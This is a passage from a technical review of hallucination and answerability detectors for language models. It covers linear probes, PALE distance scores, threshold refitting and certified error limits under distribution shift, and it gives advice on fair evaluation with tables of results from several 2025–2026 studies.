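| Nine other datasets | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Each of the three stronger shifts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under strong shifts, the rule avoids the probe's failures by not using the probe. This is a good way to limit damage, but it doesn't make the learned signal transfer. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, one of the test sets, to choose between two versions of the rule, but leaving SciQ out barely changes Llama's results.

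The rule works only as well as its fallback, answer probability. On long answers, where answer probability is nearly useless, the rule lowered the in-distribution PRR from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma.

Another way to limit the damage is to combine only scores that already work without training. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on scores such as answer probability, a model's own assessment of its answer, and agreement between sampled responses, but not on activation distances. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same domain, such as a second set of maths problems, the combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases. However, the shift between such datasets is mild, and most of the benefit came from scores that require ten extra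 responses per question.

### Distances to true and false answers

PALE uses labels differently, measuring how far a response lies from true answers and from false ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, designed it to avoid human annotation. They had Claude write a truthful answer and a made-up answer to each training question, then filtered the results with another prompt. The method still needs some labels, because the prompt for made-up answers includes the correct answer.

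The model under study then reads each question with its answer. PALE fits one mean and covariance matrix to the activations for true answers and another to those for false answers, keeping the five directions in which each group varies most. The score for a new answer is

score = distance to the true answers − distance to the false answers

A high score therefore indicates a hallucination. The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but in the accompanying text and examples, high scores indicate hallucinations. In one example, the question is where the company that bought the car maker Aixam is based. The correct answer, Roseau in Minnesota, scores −0.21, and a wrong answer, Aix-les-Bains, scores 0.74.

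The Contrastive Mahalanobis Score is a classifier, not a measure of familiarity, despite its name. It would be a linear probe if it used squared distances and a shared covariance matrix, as derived earlier. PALE uses separate covariance matrices, which make its decision boundary curved.

Li and colleagues tested PALE on four question-answering datasets. The table gives AUROCs for detecting hallucinated answers. HaloScope is a detector that learns from unlabelled responses, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to its answer.

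| Model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | PALE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Llama | HaloScope | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| OPT | PALE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| OPT | HaloScope | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| OPT | Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | PALE | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
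| Qwen2.5 | HaloScope | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

PALE beat all eleven alternatives in 10 of the 12 combinations. Both exceptions were with Llama. Perplexity and several other methods did better on CoQA, and asking the model whether its own answer was true did better on TruthfulQA, reaching 0.82. The headline improvement of 6.55 percentage points is the average gain over HaloScope on TruthfulQA, where gains ranged from 3 points for Llama to 10 for Qwen.

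An experiment on TruthfulQA shows the value of labels more directly. Using both groups of answers improved AUROC by 11.7% on average compared with using only the true answers. On all four datasets, PALE also outperformed an ordinary binary classifier trained on the same generated answers.

There is less evidence on transfer. With Llama, PALE averaged about 72% when Li and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and tested it on another. Perplexity, which needs no fitting, averages 70% on the same four datasets in the table. All four contain questions and answers, so the test doesn't cover a change of task like the one in ProbeDrift.

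### From answer quality to answerability

The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that most work on uncertainty methods evaluates scores by how well they predict correctness. A detector trained to predict correctness can learn to reject abstentions along with mistakes, because "I don't know" usually gets a poor grade when a question has a reference answer.

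The advice on building probes probably applies to new settings better than the scores do. How well answerability probes transfer also depends on the layer, so the publisher should compare middle layers on several new datasets as well as its own past questions. It could adapt the distance regression by measuring each prompt's distance from answerable prompts at every layer, then training on those distances with answerability labels. The regression would learn which layers matter, but new topics could still cause false alarms.

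Backing off to answer probability is riskier for unanswerable prompts. The system has to generate an answer first, and a model can be confident about a question that has no answer. In Wagner's experiments, a measure based on answer probabilities worked well on invented countries but was close to chance on false premises. If the publisher's system did this for the question about storing current in power plants, it would replace a doubtful probe score with one that is probably no better.

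## How should the threshold be set and the detector tested?

A system needs a threshold to act on a score. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make an old threshold useless. If the scores rise, the system refuses more answerable prompts, and if they fall, it misses more unanswerable ones.

Linear scores are prone to this kind of shift. If a format change adds the same vector c to every activation, it adds wᵀc to every score, whether or not the prompt is answerable.

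### Refitting the threshold

Lavi and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they applied directions from one dataset to another and kept the old thresholds. They then refitted only the threshold on 800 labelled validation questions from the new dataset, choosing the point on the ROC curve closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. The table shows two of the transfers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

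| Direction fitted on | Tested on | Threshold | Unanswerable caught | Answerable wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Old | 98% | 84% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | Refitted | 77% | 23% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Old | 19% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | Refitted | 78% | 13% |

With the new threshold, the MuSiQue direction worked about as well on SQuAD 2.0 as SQuAD's own direction, which caught 80% and wrongly flagged 15%. Refitting also raised F1 on SelfAware from 46–57 to 71–79. On CREPE, the refitted F1 was 59–62, which could be better or worse than flagging every question. Flagging every question would give an F1 of 40 if a quarter of the test questions had false premises, as in CREPE's official test set, but 67 if half did.

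These results are good evidence that the directions carry over to new settings, but weaker evidence that a detector would. Refitting the threshold needs labels from the new setting, and a publisher with 800 labelled questions of a new kind could train a new probe on them. The comparison with the logistic regression classifier is also uneven, because the classifier kept its old threshold. After refitting, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers for Llama, up from 7.

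Setting a threshold takes fewer labels than training a probe because a threshold is only one number. The publisher can set it for a 10% false-alarm rate using only answerable questions from the new setting, and 200 of them would give that rate to within about 2 percentage points (one standard error). But they wouldn't show how many unanswerable questions the new threshold catches.

Without labels, the publisher could flag the highest-scoring 10% of recent questions. This corrects for a shift that affects all questions' scores equally, but the system would flag 10% even in a week when every question was answerable. If the publisher instead keeps a cutoff from old data, the share flagged can change with the type of text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's cutoff so that 10% of positions in a general text collection would score above it. On other data, the share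 above the cutoff ranged from 3.8% for answers full of numbers to 12.7% for chat instructions.

Refitting the threshold can't fix a score that ranks prompts badly. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones rather than to detect unanswerable prompts. They trained the probes on textbook prose and tested them on four writing styles. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

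| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best threshold | Accuracy at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.73 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

The best threshold varies between styles across almost the whole scale, but using each style's best threshold improves accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points. Many of the probe's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a large change in the threshold may reclassify few answers. Even with these thresholds, accuracy stays at least 8 points below the textbook result because the probe also ranks the answers less accurately.

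### How many flags would be right?

The right threshold also depends on how common unanswerable prompts are. If π is their share, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 prompts are unanswerable, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 unanswerable prompts and 95 answerable ones, so about 30% of its flags are right. If a new topic raises the false-alarm rate to 40%, the detector flags 380 answerable prompts, and under 10% of its flags are right.

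A test set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions overstates how often flagged questions will be unanswerable in settings where such questions are rarer. On SQuAD 2.0, 84% of the questions flagged by Lavi and colleagues' SQuAD direction were unanswerable. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable, the figure would be about 22% with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the system prevents 40 unsupported answers but causes 95 needless refusals, so it is worth using if an unsupported answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless refusal. At a 40% false-alarm rate, an unsupported answer would have to do more than 9.5 times as much harm, or the publisher would do better with no detector.

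Choosing the threshold closest to the ideal corner of the ROC curve ignores how harmful each type of error is and how common unanswerable questions are. It gives the same weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false alarms. In the example, a point of recall is half a prompt per thousand, while a point of false alarms is 9.5 prompts. The publisher should instead estimate the total harm from both types of error at each threshold, using its own share of unanswerable questions.

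### Separate limits for two kinds of error

Another option is to set limits on the error rates and answer as many questions as those limits allow. Wagner lets the system answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of answerable questions that the model gets wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers among those the model would get right.

The system answers only if a probe's answerability score and the model's confidence in its answer both pass their thresholds. Wagner sets and checks these thresholds with three separate sets of questions:

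1. On the tuning set, train the scores and choose the two thresholds, then freeze them.
2. On the certification set, count how many unanswerable questions and how many wrong answers get through. Compute an upper bound on each true rate, and certify the policy if both bounds are within their limits.
3. On the test set, measure coverage.

The bounds come from the binomial distribution, and together they hold with at least 90% confidence. If none of n unanswerable questions gets through, the bound is the rate p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

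(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 41 questions, the bound is 0.07, below the 0.15 limit. For Qwen2.5-3B, the detector missed one of 28 unanswerable questions, so the bound was 0.16 and no policy for that model could be certified.

The table shows the results on SelfAware for Llama 3.1 8B, where all four policies met both limits.

| Policy | Bound for unanswerable questions | Bound for wrong answers | Coverage |
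|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on answer confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Threshold on answerability | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both thresholds | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| One score combining both signals | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A single confidence threshold has low coverage because the model is about as confident on unanswerable questions as on those it gets wrong. A threshold high enough to exclude the unanswerable questions also excludes many right answers. The combined score does slightly better than two thresholds, but Wagner argues that separate thresholds make it easier to attribute each risk to its own signal.

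The difference between 0.75 and 0.31 is imprecise because the test set had only 16 questions that the model got right. The two-threshold policy let through 12 of them, and the confidence threshold let through 5. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random splits, the two-threshold policy was certified in 68, with an average coverage of 0.59. In the main split, the policy met both limits for only two of the five models, Llama and Qwen2.5-14B.

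Wagner couldn't grade answers to CREPE questions automatically, so the only limit was on the share of false-premise questions answered. A limit of 15% held in four of the five models, but the system answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test set. For Llama, it would refuse 75% of sound questions to refuse 92% of those with false premises. In CREPE's natural mix, where a quarter of questions have false premises, only about 29% of those refusals would be correct.

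Coverage is this low because the signal is weak. If scores for sound and false-premise questions are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.73 puts their means 0.87 standard deviations apart. A threshold that passes 8% of false-premise questions would pass only about 30% of sound ones.

### Challenging a premise instead of refusing

A weak probe may be more useful for deciding when to check a premise, because a false alarm then does less damage. If the probe wrongly flags a sound question, the model is prompted to point out false assumptions but can still answer normally. In the Llama test described earlier, using this prompt only on flagged questions, rather than on all questions, cut challenges to sound questions from 57% to 14%, but also cut challenges to false premises from 74% to 42%. When every question got the prompt, the model invented objections such as "Neosporin is not an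 antibiotic".

The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. When every question got the prompt, the model challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its challenges gave no useful information about which premises were false. When the probe chose which questions got the prompt, the model challenged 41% of false premises and 16% of sound questions.

On a test with equal numbers of sound and false-premise questions, the probe raised the precision of Llama's challenges from 56% to 75%. With CREPE's natural mix, precision would rise from about 30% to 50%. Wagner overstates the gain in describing it as a rough tripling.

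A challenge also has to identify the right error. Wagner compared the responses to the challenge prompt with CREPE's reference corrections, using a model that classifies whether one text supports another. Only 47% of Llama's responses to false-premise questions and 61% of Qwen's passed this check. Some failed responses were correct paraphrases that the model wrongly rejected, but others replaced one false belief with another.

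### Why certified limits lapse after a shift

Certified limits assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the certification set. A change in the kinds of unanswerable question could break Wagner's limits, but a change in the overall share of unanswerable questions wouldn't, because each limit applies to a rate within one group. For example, a system might answer 7% of the familiar kind and 98% of a new kind that the probe scores like answerable questions. If the new kind makes up 30% of unanswerable questions, the system will answer about 34% of all unanswerable questions, more than twice the limit.

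*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) derives that the expected risk on new data exceeds the original limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. If it is 0.3, a limit of 0.15 becomes 0.45. For an entirely new kind of question, the distance could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

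Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured these failures for wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions. They chose a threshold on the probability of the selected option to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. When they switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%. A threshold fitted to the new prompt reduced it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording of the prompt caused almost no change.

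A shift in difficulty also pushed the error rate above the limit more often. When hard questions rose from a third of the data to half, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% without the shift. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented this. The publisher could similarly set a threshold for each topic if it had enough labelled questions on each.

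Recertifying an error limit of 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 labelled answers. With only 25, the upper bound on the error rate is 11.3% even if every answer is correct. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B to a new dataset, 25 labelled examples were too few to certify the system to answer any questions, 50 allowed it to answer 28% of them, and 500 allowed 70%.

A threshold can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Across eight small models, testing only under the original settings substantially overstated reliability. The publisher should therefore recheck its thresholds if it compresses its model.

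### A fair test of probes and distance scores

A direct comparison of the distance score and the probe should use the same model, prompts, layer and token position for both. The answerable prompts in the distance score's reference set should also be the probe's answerable training examples. The probe is also trained on labelled unanswerable prompts, so the comparison measures how much those add. A layer may favour one method, so the comparison should cover several layers. Any choice among them should use only the kinds of prompt available in training.

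The test should include kinds of unanswerable questions that were absent from training. For example, the publisher could train on questions with missing information and test on false premises, nonexistent entities and speculative questions, then repeat this with a different kind in training. The test should also include answerable questions on new topics, because otherwise a distance score could do well by flagging every unfamiliar question.

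| Test group | Example | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, familiar topic | A question that an existing article answers | False alarm |
| Answerable, new topic | A question that a newly added article answers | False alarm |
| Unanswerable, training kind | A question whose answer is missing from its article | Miss |
| Unanswerable, held-out kind, familiar topic | A false premise about a subject already covered | Miss |
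| Unanswerable, held-out kind, new topic | A false premise about a newly covered subject | Miss |

Each held-out kind also needs answerable partners with similar wording and format and, for invented entities, equally unfamiliar names.

Changing one thing at a time makes a detector's failures easier to explain. The AUROC of Mishra and colleagues' probes fell by 0.10 on average when only the writing style changed, by 0.03 on new medical specialties, and by 0.21 on another exam dataset, MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training data brought no improvement (0.559 compared with 0.561), so format was probably not the cause of the drop on that dataset. The same approach could separate the effect of a new kind of unanswerability from the effect of the new format that often comes with it.

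A word-count classifier is the first of three baselines that would show whether using activations improves detection. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studied probes for harmful requests, recommends testing this baseline on at least one dataset not used for training. Its probes clearly outperformed the word-count classifier on one test set but had a much smaller advantage on another.

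The second baseline is the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the third is the model's response when asked whether it can answer correctly. On SelfAware, Wagner found that asking gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for three Qwen models. On CREPE, asking gave 0.54 to 0.66. In their survey of earlier probes, Stacey and colleagues also found that 46% of papers left out strong baselines that need no training, and 54% tested only one type of shift.

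The results should include AUROC and the recall and false-alarm rates at a threshold chosen before the test. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transferred probes for unsafe content from one model to another and found that recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell more than AUROC. On one dataset, recall was 82% for a probe trained on the model it was tested on and 55% for a transferred probe.

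The ranking of scores near the threshold can greatly affect how many questions a system answers. In Salem and colleagues' tests, a system using a linear probe trained to predict correctness could answer only 5% of questions within the error limit, compared with 85% when it used the probability of the selected option. The probe probably ranked too many wrong answers among its most confident ones. Salem and colleagues attribute the result to poor calibration, but they took their candidate thresholds from the quantiles of the scores, so rescaling the probe's output would probably not have helped.

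A second set of results could refit the thresholds, giving both methods the same labels and stating how many were used. This would show whether a failure came from the threshold or from the ranking. With 300 prompts in each group, a recall of 80% would have a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 10 points for a group of 16. Repeating the test with different training samples would show how much the results depend on the choice of training prompts.
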